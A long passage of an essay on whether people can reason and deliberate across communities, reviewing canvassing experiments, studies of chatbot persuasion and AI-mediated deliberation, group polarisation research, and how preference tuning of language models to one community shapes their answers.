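Opinions about the law changed less clearly. The first two surveys found no difference, possibly because many voters did not know the word "transgender". Once the survey defined the word, support for the law was 0.36 points higher, on a scale from −3 to +3, among voters who had had the conversation. After everyone was shown an advertisement attacking such laws, support fell in both groups, but the difference between them remained.

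Fifteen of the canvassers were transgender and told voters so, and 41 were not. Both groups were effective, though with only 15 transgender canvassers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. All the canvassers were uninvited strangers working for a cause that many of the voters opposed.

The conversation may have worked by helping voters see a likeness between their own experience and that of transgender people in general. Aristotle thought that people pity those whose misfortune they can imagine happening to themselves, and the question about being judged would help voters imagine it. However, Broockman and Kalla did not test each part of the conversation separately, so they cannot be certain that taking another person's perspective caused the change.

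An earlier study, LaCour and Green's *When contact changes minds* (2014), had claimed that the canvasser's identity mattered a great deal. It reported that 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers had talked to 972 voters about same-sex marriage, and that both groups had large effects at first but only the gay canvassers' effects lasted for nine months. While preparing their own research, Broockman and Kalla found problems with the data. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, they and Peter Aronow showed that the starting opinions were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey, and that the changes over time looked like random noise. They concluded that nobody had collected the data as the article described. *Science* retracted the article nine days later with Green's agreement, according to the press release that Throckmorton (2015) reproduces.

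The retracted claim is not evidence of anything. Even if true, it would have been odd support for the view that people listen only to their own kind, since most of the voters would have been straight and the lasting change would have come from talking to someone gay.

### A speaker that belongs to no community

If people could learn only from members of their own group, a text-based chatbot should persuade almost nobody, because it has no group identity. Canvassers always have one, which their voices and clothes help voters guess.

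In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, an especially difficult audience, to describe the theory and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. It occurred even among people who said the belief was important to their identity. Most of them still believed the theory to some degree, but the reduction is hard to explain if beliefs tied to identity are closed to argument from outside.

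Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and that it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A chatbot might overcome the lack of a shared identity in at least two ways. It might benefit from seeming neutral, since it has no stake in the outcome, which would mean that people can trust a speaker with no identity at all. Or it might benefit from adopting the manner and values of whoever is talking to it, which would suggest that people still want a speaker to be like them, even if the likeness is false.

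Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested part of both explanations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*. In an experiment with 955 people, a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs. The researchers randomly varied whether they described it as an AI or a human expert, and whether it wrote in a human-like conversational tone. The chatbot reduced people's confidence in their beliefs in every condition, and neither change made a significant difference. It worked even when people were told it was a human expert, which counts against neutrality as the main explanation, and a human-like tone was not necessary either. But the supposed expert was still a stranger, and the experiment did not test a chatbot that claimed to share the person's party or church.

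Researchers have come closer to testing mimicry by giving a model personal information about the people it talks to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was clearly more persuasive than human opponents, raising the odds that a participant would agree with it more after the debate by 81 per cent (margin of error 26 to 161 per cent). Without them, it was about as persuasive as a person.

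*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, with three experiments, nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Using personal information to tailor the conversation to the participant added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Instructing the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence helped much more, making it about 27 per cent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. An instruction to imitate the doorstep technique, by asking about the person's experiences before making a case, did worse than the plain one. The technique may have worked in Miami partly because a person was standing there and listening.

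The smaller study compared GPT-4 with human debaters and measured agreement differently, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. Giving a model someone's age and party also does not make it pose as a member of that party. It may instead choose arguments that the person is likely to accept, as Aristotle advised speakers to do. Mimicry remains possible, but the larger study suggests that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information quickly.

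This is puzzling because the research at Northwestern found that people who bombarded others with facts were not very persuasive. A chatbot can respond on any topic to the specific evidence someone has just given, which few people could do without preparation. Conceding a point to a machine may also be less humiliating than conceding it to a neighbour who will remember. If so, a chatbot would benefit from having no community, though an anonymous human expert might have the same advantage.

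False information can also persuade. In the larger study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Participants mostly could not check these claims during the conversation, so they had to trust the model. An upstream grower who wants to know how much water grain needs might accept a chatbot's figure because it comes with a detailed explanation. The downstream farmers would at least risk their reputation by giving a wrong figure.

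### Why influence is not yet deliberation

The models in these experiments mostly had instructions to persuade, but people also change their opinions when they merely discuss an issue with a chatbot. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a set of policy proposals or travel with one of six chatbots. The 65 proposals came from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue in groups and questions competing experts. The researchers could therefore compare the effect of talking to a chatbot with that of talking to other citizens.

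A typical conversation about the proposals lasted ten minutes, and about 44 per cent of participants said it had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the chatbot conversations. The conversations about travel had no such effect. The six models, which came from different companies, showed no clear differences. This suggests that the chatbots did more than push people in arbitrary directions.

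But only the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average distance between the parties fell by 0.31 points in the polls. After the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points larger, a change too small to distinguish from chance. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out after talking to the chatbots, though there was only weak evidence that this happened more than in the travel conversations. Hewitt and his co-authors warn that even where chatbots and polls produce similar opinions, they may do so in very different ways.

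Two people who change their minds privately may still know nothing about each other. Argyle and colleagues (2025), who also used language models to study persuasion, found that messages could moderate some people's political opinions but had weaker and less consistent effects on people's willingness to extend democratic rights and respect to their opponents. A downstream farmer could come to accept a smaller share of the river and still think the upstream council had no right to ask for it.

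Deliberation, as Bächtiger and colleagues define it, is mutual. A chatbot can concede a point, but its concession binds nobody, because it has no vote in either town and no authority to speak for one. An upstream grower might explain to it why his trees cannot survive on less than thirty measures, and it might agree completely, but the downstream council would be no better informed. If he made the same case to the council, its members could ask to see the trees, and one of them might change their mind about what the orchards need.

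## What happens when groups deliberate alone or together

Most political talk happens in groups, often among people who already agree. Several experiments have compared discussion within one community with discussion across two. The results mostly count against the idea that people can reason only with members of their own community, which predicts that discussion within a community will go well and discussion across communities will fail.

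### How like-minded groups become more extreme

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to end up leaning further that way. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*. If six growers mildly favour keeping most of the river, they will probably favour it strongly after an evening's discussion. If six farmers downstream hold a similar meeting, the two towns will disagree more, although nobody has spoken to an opponent. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes this as a striking regularity. Sunstein (2000) recalls Aristotle's claim that many people can judge better together, and asks whether and when it is true.

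Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. One is a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose each of the six growers arrives with two good arguments for keeping the water, and no two growers share an argument. Everyone may leave knowing twelve arguments for keeping it and hardly any against. The growers have responded sensibly to what they heard, but it was a biased sample. The other mechanism is *social comparison*. People want their group to think well of them, so a grower who considered himself firm about the river may take a harder line when he finds that his neighbours are firmer.

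Psychologists tested the two mechanisms separately by telling some people only where others stood and giving other people only arguments. Daniel Isenberg reviewed these experiments in 1986 and concluded that both mechanisms operate, but that arguments usually have the larger effect. A group's arguments can be one-sided even if its members feel no attachment to each other. Social comparison probably depends more on a shared identity, because people care most about their standing in groups they belong to. If so, a strong common identity could make a group reason worse.

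The best-known political experiment, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), brought together 63 Colorado citizens in small groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on an answer. Members gave their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussion.

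The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The largest shift was in Colorado Springs, where average support for an international treaty on global warming fell from about 5 to about 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. The Boulder groups could not become much more supportive of the treaty, since they started above 9. A second article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), emphasises that even the anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike. The members were therefore not just saying what the group wanted to hear.

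Schkade and his co-authors had no mixed groups, so they could not show that mixing would have prevented the shift. In a larger British experiment, described in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, researchers randomly assigned supporters of political parties to discuss a policy either with fellow supporters or in a mixed group. Those who talked only to their own side ended up further from their opponents on the policy and liked them less.

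### Like-minded groups with rules

The Colorado groups had no trained moderators or balanced briefing. Deliberative polls have both, and Sunstein accepts that their groups do not systematically polarise. He attributes this to their distinctive setting, but the groups are also mixed, so either the mixing or the setting could explain the difference.

In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, a conference paper that preceded their 2015 article on the same experiment, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) compared like-minded and mixed groups in the same setting. They measured attitudes to immigration in the Finnish region of Turku with 14 questions, scoring each person from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most in favour). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the others to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four opponents and four supporters. Both types of group heard the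 same short factual briefing and then talked for about four hours. Moderators read out rules about respecting other opinions, giving reasons and staying open to other views, and they intervened if someone dominated, withdrew or became abusive. A control group only filled in the surveys.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, like-minded | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 |
| Opponents, mixed | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 |
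| Opponents, control | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 |
| Supporters, like-minded | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 |
| Supporters, mixed | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 |
| Supporters, control | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 |

Opponents of immigration became slightly more favourable to it, rather than more extreme, when they talked among themselves. Those in mixed groups became much more favourable. Grönlund and his co-authors conclude that deliberative rules curb polarisation.

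The control group complicates this conclusion. Its supporters and opponents both moved half a point towards the middle without any discussion. Grönlund and his co-authors suggest that the surveys made people reflect. Part of the change may also be a statistical effect, because people selected for strong answers on one day tend to give milder ones the next time. Opponents in like-minded groups moved only 0.17 points more than those in the control group, so the discussion itself may have done little to make them more tolerant. Supporters in like-minded groups moved 0.80 points further from the middle than those in the control group, which looks more like ordinary polarisation than their raw change does. The firmest result comes from the mixed groups, where opponents moved 1.30 points more than those in the control group, so opposing arguments evidently influenced them.

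Every group in this experiment had rules, so it could not show what happens without them. Researchers in Finland later tested this with 202 people, who discussed the status of the Swedish language in like-minded groups. Half of the groups had a facilitator and rules, and the rest talked freely. Opinions became more extreme in the free groups but not in the others. People who agree can avoid polarising, but they seem to need help such as a facilitator and rules.

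*Deliberative Distortions*, by Robert Luskin and colleagues, argues that one group discussing one issue proves little, because anything may happen in a single case. They therefore examined 21 deliberative polls, with about 2,600 pairings of a group with an issue. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to polarise, or for members to move towards the views of the socially advantaged.

Grönlund and his co-authors also suggest that deliberation may favour tolerant opinions, because prejudice is hard to defend with general principles. This may be true of some questions, but not always. When almost 300 German citizens briefly deliberated online about political rights for foreigners, those who already had negative views tended to become more sceptical, and they had more developed arguments afterwards. Deliberation can therefore be thoughtful and still move the views of two communities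 further apart.

### The case for meeting alone

Political theorists call discussion among people who already hold similar views *enclave deliberation*. Jane Mansbridge defended enclaves for people with little power. Such people may lack words for a complaint because nobody has asked them about it, and they may defer to more confident speakers in a mixed meeting. In an enclave, they can try out arguments before opponents hear them. Sunstein agrees that enclaves can protect people against injustice but warns that they can also fragment a society.

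In *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund argue that some people are less well equipped to face political disagreement, and that a discussion with peers may make it easier for them to take part at all. Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond studied a meeting in California where members of disadvantaged groups discussed public broadband. They reported in 2009 that participants learned about the issue, gained confidence and trusted others more, and that their opinions did not polarise. This enclave was well supported, because the organisers gave participants information and access to experts.

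It is hard to say which groups deserve an enclave, a private meeting of their own. The upstream town controls the sluices and the downstream town controls the road, so each can claim to be the weaker party. Powerful people also like to meet in private, and hearing only one side's arguments does more damage when the group can act on them. What happens after the enclave meets probably matters most. If downstream labourers meet on Monday to work out their case and the full council hears it on Wednesday, the enclave has added arguments to the common pool. If the labourers never meet anyone else, their opponents learn nothing from them, and they cannot find out which of their own arguments are weak.

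Even a like-minded group can think about people outside it. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä's *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment*, which used the immigration experiment, found that participants' empathy with immigrants rose to some extent in the like-minded groups too, though they were still imagining what immigrants might say. In the mixed experiment on opinions, opponents of immigration who had an immigrant in their group moved 0.80 points further on average, but the figure is uncertain because only 28 people were in this position.

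### Discussion across hostile lines

Finns' disagreement about immigration is milder than a conflict between communities that have killed each other's members. In January 2007, Robert Luskin, Ian O'Flynn, James Fishkin and David Russell held a deliberative poll in Omagh, Northern Ireland, where a bomb had killed 29 people less than nine years earlier. Most Catholic and Protestant children there attended separate schools. The organisers interviewed a random sample of local parents, and about 130 of them spent a day discussing the schools' future in small mixed groups.

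In *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (2014), Luskin and his co-authors reported that the parents learned a good deal and changed some of their opinions about the schools. Catholics and Protestants also came to see each other as more trustworthy and more open to reason. They began without that trust, so it cannot have been a precondition. But they shared the role of parent, and the topic was practical. Dryzek's advice to discuss needs instead of identities fits this case well, although schools in Northern Ireland are closely tied to identity.

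In *Building bridges across political divides* (2014), Didier Caluwaerts and Kris Deschouwer compared groups of Dutch speakers, groups of French speakers and mixed groups in Belgium as they discussed relations between the language communities. The mixed groups deliberated better than those with one language, judged by how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated others. A possible explanation is that people take more trouble to give reasons when they expect disagreement than when they expect their own group to agree. The result is the opposite of what one would expect if good deliberation needed a shared identity, but fewer than a hundred people took part, so it is suggestive at best.

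The largest of these events was America in One Room. In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. The voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in mixed groups, and questioned competing experts. A control group stayed home and answered the same surveys. In 2021, Fishkin and his co-authors reported that participants' opinions on the most divisive proposals had moved much closer together, and that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other less afterward.

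In Fishkin's account in Colorado Politics (2026), Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, but during the discussions they learned that the immigrants pay sales and social security taxes and have low crime rates. This looks like the argument-pool mechanism working in the opposite direction, since each side heard facts and reasons that seldom came up within its own group.

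All the participants were Americans, so the event does not show what people can do without a shared nationality. But the control group was also American and changed much less, so something that happened at the event must have brought the participants together.

### What the organisers supplied

Members of a community usually have some trust in each other, some common premises and a customary way of taking turns. The organisers of these events provided substitutes. Moderators made sure everyone could speak, so a shy participant did not have to rely on the goodwill of the other side. The briefing gave everybody the same facts to start from, and experts answered questions from both sides. The participants also shared the task of assessing particular proposals.

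These substitutes also require trust, but in the organisers rather than the opponents. An upstream grower who thinks every downstream farmer is a liar can still take part if he trusts the moderator to stop them from shouting him down. He will stay away if he thinks the moderator is on their side. The two councils therefore have to agree on a moderator, but if they choose one from a third town, this might be easier than trusting each other.

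The Finnish briefing kept its information balanced by leaving out politically controversial subjects, including statistics on crime and unemployment, although participants were likely to argue about these. Average scores on the immigration questions rose from 43 to 63 per cent, with similar gains in all four kinds of group. But people who learned more did not change their attitudes more, so what participants heard from each other may have mattered more than the briefing slides.

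*When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* reports similar evidence from a field experiment on American fiscal policy, in which the organisers randomly assigned people to small groups. Participants who thought the discussion well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. This may mean that information persuades, but people may also call a discussion well informed because it persuaded them.

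How a meeting ends probably matters too. The Colorado groups tried to reach a joint answer, which gives members a reason to go along with the rest. In the Finnish groups and the deliberative polls, people only gave their private opinions at the end, so nobody had to give way publicly. That makes honest reflection easier, but it also means these events were less demanding than the task facing the two councils. A parent in Omagh could decide that Protestants were reasonable without having to close a school. The councils have to divide sixty measures of water, and each must then explain the result to the people it represents.

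Organisers cannot prevent all friction. In the Finnish mixed groups, people who felt that others interrupted or dominated, or who found it hard to listen to disagreement, moved less towards the permissive side. A moderator can deal with interruptions more easily than with a participant's discomfort with hearing opposing views.

### Who comes and what lasts

People who agree to spend a day with their opponents may be unusually willing to listen. Grönlund and his co-authors recorded how their sample shrank:

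- They sent the first survey to 12,000 adults, and 4,681 answered.
- Of these, 3,232 allowed further contact, and 2,601 remained after the researchers excluded the moderates.
- 805 completed a second survey and volunteered, and the researchers invited 366 of them, half from each side.
- 207 came, of whom 121 supported immigration and 86 opposed it.

The opponents who stayed away were more hostile to immigration than those who came, so the experiment can show how discussion affects fairly open-minded opponents, but not whether it would affect the most hostile in the same way. The researchers gave each participant a gift certificate worth 90 euros. Payment helps with recruitment, but it may not attract people who expect to be insulted.

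The claim that deliberation between communities is impossible fails even when participants choose to take part, but this self-selection matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if whole towns took part.

The evidence on lasting effects is uneven. In Finland, the opinions of the mixed groups hardly changed in the three weeks after the event, and opponents from the like-minded groups became a little more favourable to immigration. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Jachimowicz and Puppe, who appear to describe the same experiment, found that deliberation made choices more moderate in both like-minded and mixed groups. But the effect disappeared when people went back to deciding alone, perhaps because they had followed the group's norm without adopting it.

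Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 article by Fishkin and colleagues as evidence that deliberation has a lasting effect in reducing hostility between parties. But that article's main finding was that, a year after America in One Room, participants differed from the control group in both their voting intentions and their actual votes. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement, which people can have without remaining less hostile to the other party.

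Later rounds of America in One Room, on climate and energy in 2021 and democratic reform in 2023, took place online, on a platform that automatically runs the agenda and the speaker queue. This removed the need for flights, hotels and most human moderators. Enríquez and his co-authors point out that the need for trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments limits even well-funded deliberative polls to a few hundred people. They argue that AI could extend deliberation to many more, provided it supports people's reasoning rather than replacing it.

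### A machine as mediator

Much recent work on AI mediation builds on the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small British group wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine these predictions and showed the group the winning statement. The members then criticised it, and the language model revised it.

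Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators somewhat more than half the time, and their opinions were closer together afterwards. The machine's revisions also gave weight to the minority's criticisms. But participants wrote to the machine and not to each other. This arrangement may suit people who cannot bear to meet, though it gives them little chance to learn that their opponents are honest.

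*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects to treating such results as evidence of good deliberation. If a model writes a statement and revises it after people rate it, their final approval shows that the model can find wording people like, not that they understand the issue or each other any better. The objection is sound for approval, since a statement that "both towns depend on the river and deserve fairness" might please everyone without dividing any of the sixty measures. It is weaker against the finding that opinions moved closer together, though people can also converge because a fluent text obscures their differences.

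The hardest test so far involved Israelis and Palestinians during the war that followed the attack of 7 October 2023. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the Alliance for Middle East Peace between April and July 2024. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They contributed and assessed statements over several rounds, and language models helped process them. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with each of the final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders.

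The process relied partly on *bridging-based ranking*, which favours statements that people on both sides of a divide support. A simple version scores each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. Suppose two towns of equal size share a river. Plan A is approved by 96 per cent of people in the upstream town and 50 per cent in the downstream town, and plan B by 72 per cent upstream and 68 per cent downstream. Plan A has the higher average approval, 73 per cent against 70, but a bridging rule picks plan B because its lowest approval is 68 per cent, against 50 for plan A.

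Konya and colleagues' result is strong evidence that people from two nations at war can find common demands. However, all the participants already worked for peace, which may have given them a common purpose or even a shared identity across nationalities. We cannot infer from this result what would happen with a random sample of Israelis and Palestinians, many of whom would refuse the invitation.

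### People missing from the summary

Bridging also has a cost for those whose views cross no divide. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that a search for consensus may erase minority voices. They compared several ways of choosing a few opinions to represent a large discussion. One requirement they consider comes from the theory of voting. Suppose *n* people each approve some of the opinions on a list, and an algorithm selects *k* opinions for a report. The selection satisfies *justified representation* if:

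for every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve some opinion in common, at least one member of the group approves a selected opinion.

If 100 people take part and the report has room for five opinions, a group needs at least 20 members to be guaranteed any representation. Suppose 20 herders from the hills all want a pool for their flocks. The algorithm must then select at least one opinion that at least one herder approves. This guarantee is weak, because that opinion might be "drinking water comes first" and the report might never mention the pool. Hafid and colleagues also tested stricter rules, which divide participants evenly among the selected opinions, and found that no method was best by every democratic standard. Somebody therefore has to choose between consensus and representation before the algorithm runs, and the participants should probably know who made that choice.

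Such choices are harder to see when a language model writes a summary in its own words. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a case study with 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. The researchers asked participants whether they thought their opinion was a minority one, then measured how well each summary represented it. Every model represented the opinions of people who thought they were in the minority less well than other opinions. Two questions are few, and people can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, but the result is plausible because a summary has to leave something out and rare opinions are the easiest to drop.

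Other researchers have used AI to represent people who are absent. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool at a three-day assembly of 19 students on campus sustainability. The tool used the discussion to generate characters whom the decisions might affect, such as the owner of a small local business, along with objections they might raise. The students said that this raised points they had missed, and some groups asked the expert panel about small businesses. But one student feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute" for inviting different people. An invented business owner cannot correct a false account of her costs or reject a bad compromise, so the tool seems most useful for working out whom to invite.

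Many people are also reluctant to join a forum that AI helps to run. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of deliberation tasks, such as summarising or checking facts, and randomly varied whether a human or an AI performed each one. When an AI performed the task, people were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Both ratings were about 0.3 points lower, on scales where the average answer was close to 4. People were especially wary of AI that summarised opinions or structured arguments, which researchers regard as its most promising uses, but they accepted AI fact-checking about as readily as human fact-checking.

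Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about hypothetical events, whereas the people who used the Habermas Machine had seen what it wrote and often liked it. Experience may therefore reduce the reluctance. But people decide whether to attend before they have that experience, and those who saw many benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance anyway. If the two towns announced that a machine would summarise their joint meeting, the residents who distrust machines might stay at home. The summary would then omit their views, even if the algorithm treated everyone else's fairly.

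## What happens when an AI system is tuned to one community

Residents who distrust a language model shared by both towns might accept one of their own. The upstream and downstream councils could each order a model that answers the way their residents like. The companies that built these models would be treating each town as a *homogeneous user group*, meaning people so alike in values and background that one set of preferences can represent them all. Whether such models would help the towns reason together depends on how tuning changes the answers and how alike the people in each town are.

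### From ratings to answers

Tuning usually starts with raters comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the raters' judgements shape the values a model learns, although managers and clients often decide which values come first.

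Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *r*(X) and *r*(Y) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a rater prefers X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))

Equal scores imply a probability of one half. If raters prefer X at a rate *p*, the gap between the scores must be

*r*(X) − *r*(Y) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

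Finally, developers adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. They also penalise it for moving away from the original model, since a model that pursued the score alone could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The adjustment maximises

average reward − *β* × distance from the original model

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. When there are only two possible answers, and developers use the standard measure of distance, the best solution multiplies the original odds of X against Y by e^(gap/*β*).

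Suppose people ask a model what to do with the river in a drought. Answer X is to water the orchards first, because dead trees take ten years to replace. Answer Y is to cut both towns' shares equally. Upstream raters prefer X 90 per cent of the time and downstream raters 20 per cent. If 90 per cent of the raters come from upstream, the pooled rate of preference for X is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The table assumes that the original model gave X and Y equally often.

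| Raters | Rate of preferring X | Reward gap | X after tuning, *β* = 1 | X after tuning, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 90% | 99% |
| Downstream only | 0.20 | −1.39 | 20% | 6% |
| Pooled | 0.83 | 1.59 | 83% | 96% |

With the weaker penalty, the pooled model gives X 96 per cent of the time. A downstream user would rarely see the answer that raters from her town prefer 80 per cent of the time, even if nobody at the company has anything against her town.

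Pooling also hides who disagreed. Of every 100 choices, 17 go to Y, nine from upstream raters and eight from downstream raters. A developer who doesn't know where the raters live cannot tell the downstream town's steady objection from ordinary variation upstream. The reward gap would be the same if all the raters came from a single town where everyone preferred X 83 per cent of the time. The outcome also depends on which raters are recruited, since X scores higher whenever more than about 43 per cent of them come from upstream.

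Separate models would remove this error, but they would give opposite advice about the same river. With the weaker penalty, each town's model would also exaggerate the town's majority opinion. Upstream raters prefer X 90% of the time, but their model would recommend it 99% of the time.

### Voice, advice and the neighbours' case

Tuning can change how a model speaks, what it recommends, and how fairly it states outsiders' arguments. A model tuned to the upstream community might use the local word for a sluice and give the right dates for the rites, yet still recommend equal cuts. Another might sound like a foreign lawyer but recommend saving the orchards.

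The ability to state outside arguments is the easiest of these to lose by accident. Upstream raters may mark down a good statement of the downstream case because they dislike its conclusion. The model would then learn to give a weak version, such as that grain farmers always want more. Upstream raters may not notice the problem, because they may think the weak version is what people downstream believe. Asking downstream residents whether they recognise their own case would be a better test.

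On Aristotle's account, speaking in a local voice and arguing from its users' own opinions would help a tuned model persuade insiders. But he also thought that advisers needed goodwill, and he saw an advantage in pooling different people's judgements, which growers would lose if they all consulted the same model. An outsider, such as a downstream councillor, might question the upstream model to learn which premises upstream people accept, provided that it reports their opinions accurately.

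Deliberative democrats would worry more about the reasons the model gives than about its voice. Upstream users who have heard only arguments from the prophet's grant would come to a joint meeting with no argument the downstream council could accept, and its replies would surprise them. Downstream residents would also complain that they had no part in shaping advice that affects their water. A model's answer is not a law, so this complaint is weak while growers use the model to plan their planting. It becomes much stronger if the upstream council starts using the model to draft its water rules.

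### How alike the members are

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much it matters whose ratings a language model is tuned on. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety filters gave to gender-related questions. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The researchers then tuned seven fairly small language models on different groups' ratings.

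The choice of raters had a consistent but small effect on the models' scores. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Ali and colleagues describe these as differences of three to five percentage points.

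These results do not show that any group's model was better for its own members, because the answers were scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than by people from each group. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. But conservative and Black participants had given the same original answers higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did, so they might have been quite satisfied with answers to which GPT-4o-mini gave low scores.

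Members of each group also disagreed with one another about what was toxic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A company that tuned a model to conservatives would have to choose which conservatives' judgments to use, or average them.

How the researchers handled disagreement made more difference than whose ratings they used. Tuning reduced toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every rating and by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each answer. The reduction fell to 0.158 when they used the majority's rating and to 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. That last method discards most of the data, since raters disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases. Averaging also leaves just one rating for each answer, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all,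 so majority voting probably did worse because it discards how many people objected and how strongly. If so, even a model for one town should be trained on ratings that show how its residents disagree.

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, are more optimistic about communities. They argue that members share enough values for community models to be a practical compromise between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person. To test whether models can learn what communities prefer, they built 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit forums. Models received a description of a community and, in one task, had to pick the comment its members liked best. The most accurate of 17 models was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing, as there were four options on average. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which general models probably already serve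 worst.

Votes within the forums were also divided. On average, they were about as spread out as an even split between three comments, though Lin and Wei had deliberately picked contrasting comments.

The results also suggest that a model can imitate how a community writes without being able to predict what its members prefer. DeepSeek-R1 was rated highest at writing like a given community, but it picked the preferred comment only 32 per cent of the time, less often than most of the other models. Other language models judged the writing, and the test limited the length of answers, which may have cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before it reached a choice. Newer models may also do better at both tasks. Still, an upstream grower has little reason to conclude that a model understands orchards because it writes in his dialect.

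### When a model claims to know one's country

*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 316 people from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Participants talked with a chatbot in their own language about subjects such as abortion and genetically modified food. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first presented arguments from both sides as people in the participant's country make them. The second presented both sides without matching them to the participant's culture, and the third kept arguing for one side.

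The Americans' gain in empathy was indirect. Those who talked with the unmatched two-sided chatbot reported more positive emotion during the conversation, which was associated with greater empathy for other cultures afterwards. The estimated indirect effect was 0.038, with a margin of error from 0.003 to 0.073. Americans who were more satisfied with the chatbot also showed more empathy. The researchers could not randomly assign emotion or satisfaction, so they cannot be sure that either caused the change.

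Latin Americans showed no such gain. They were more likely than Americans to call the chatbot disrespectful, whichever version they used. A Brazilian participant complained that an answer about genetically modified crops showed a lack of knowledge and read like an essay for the national school exam. The matched chatbot had instructions to represent views from the participant's country, but these could not supply knowledge the model lacked. Villanueva and colleagues attribute this lack to its training data, very little of which was in languages other than English.

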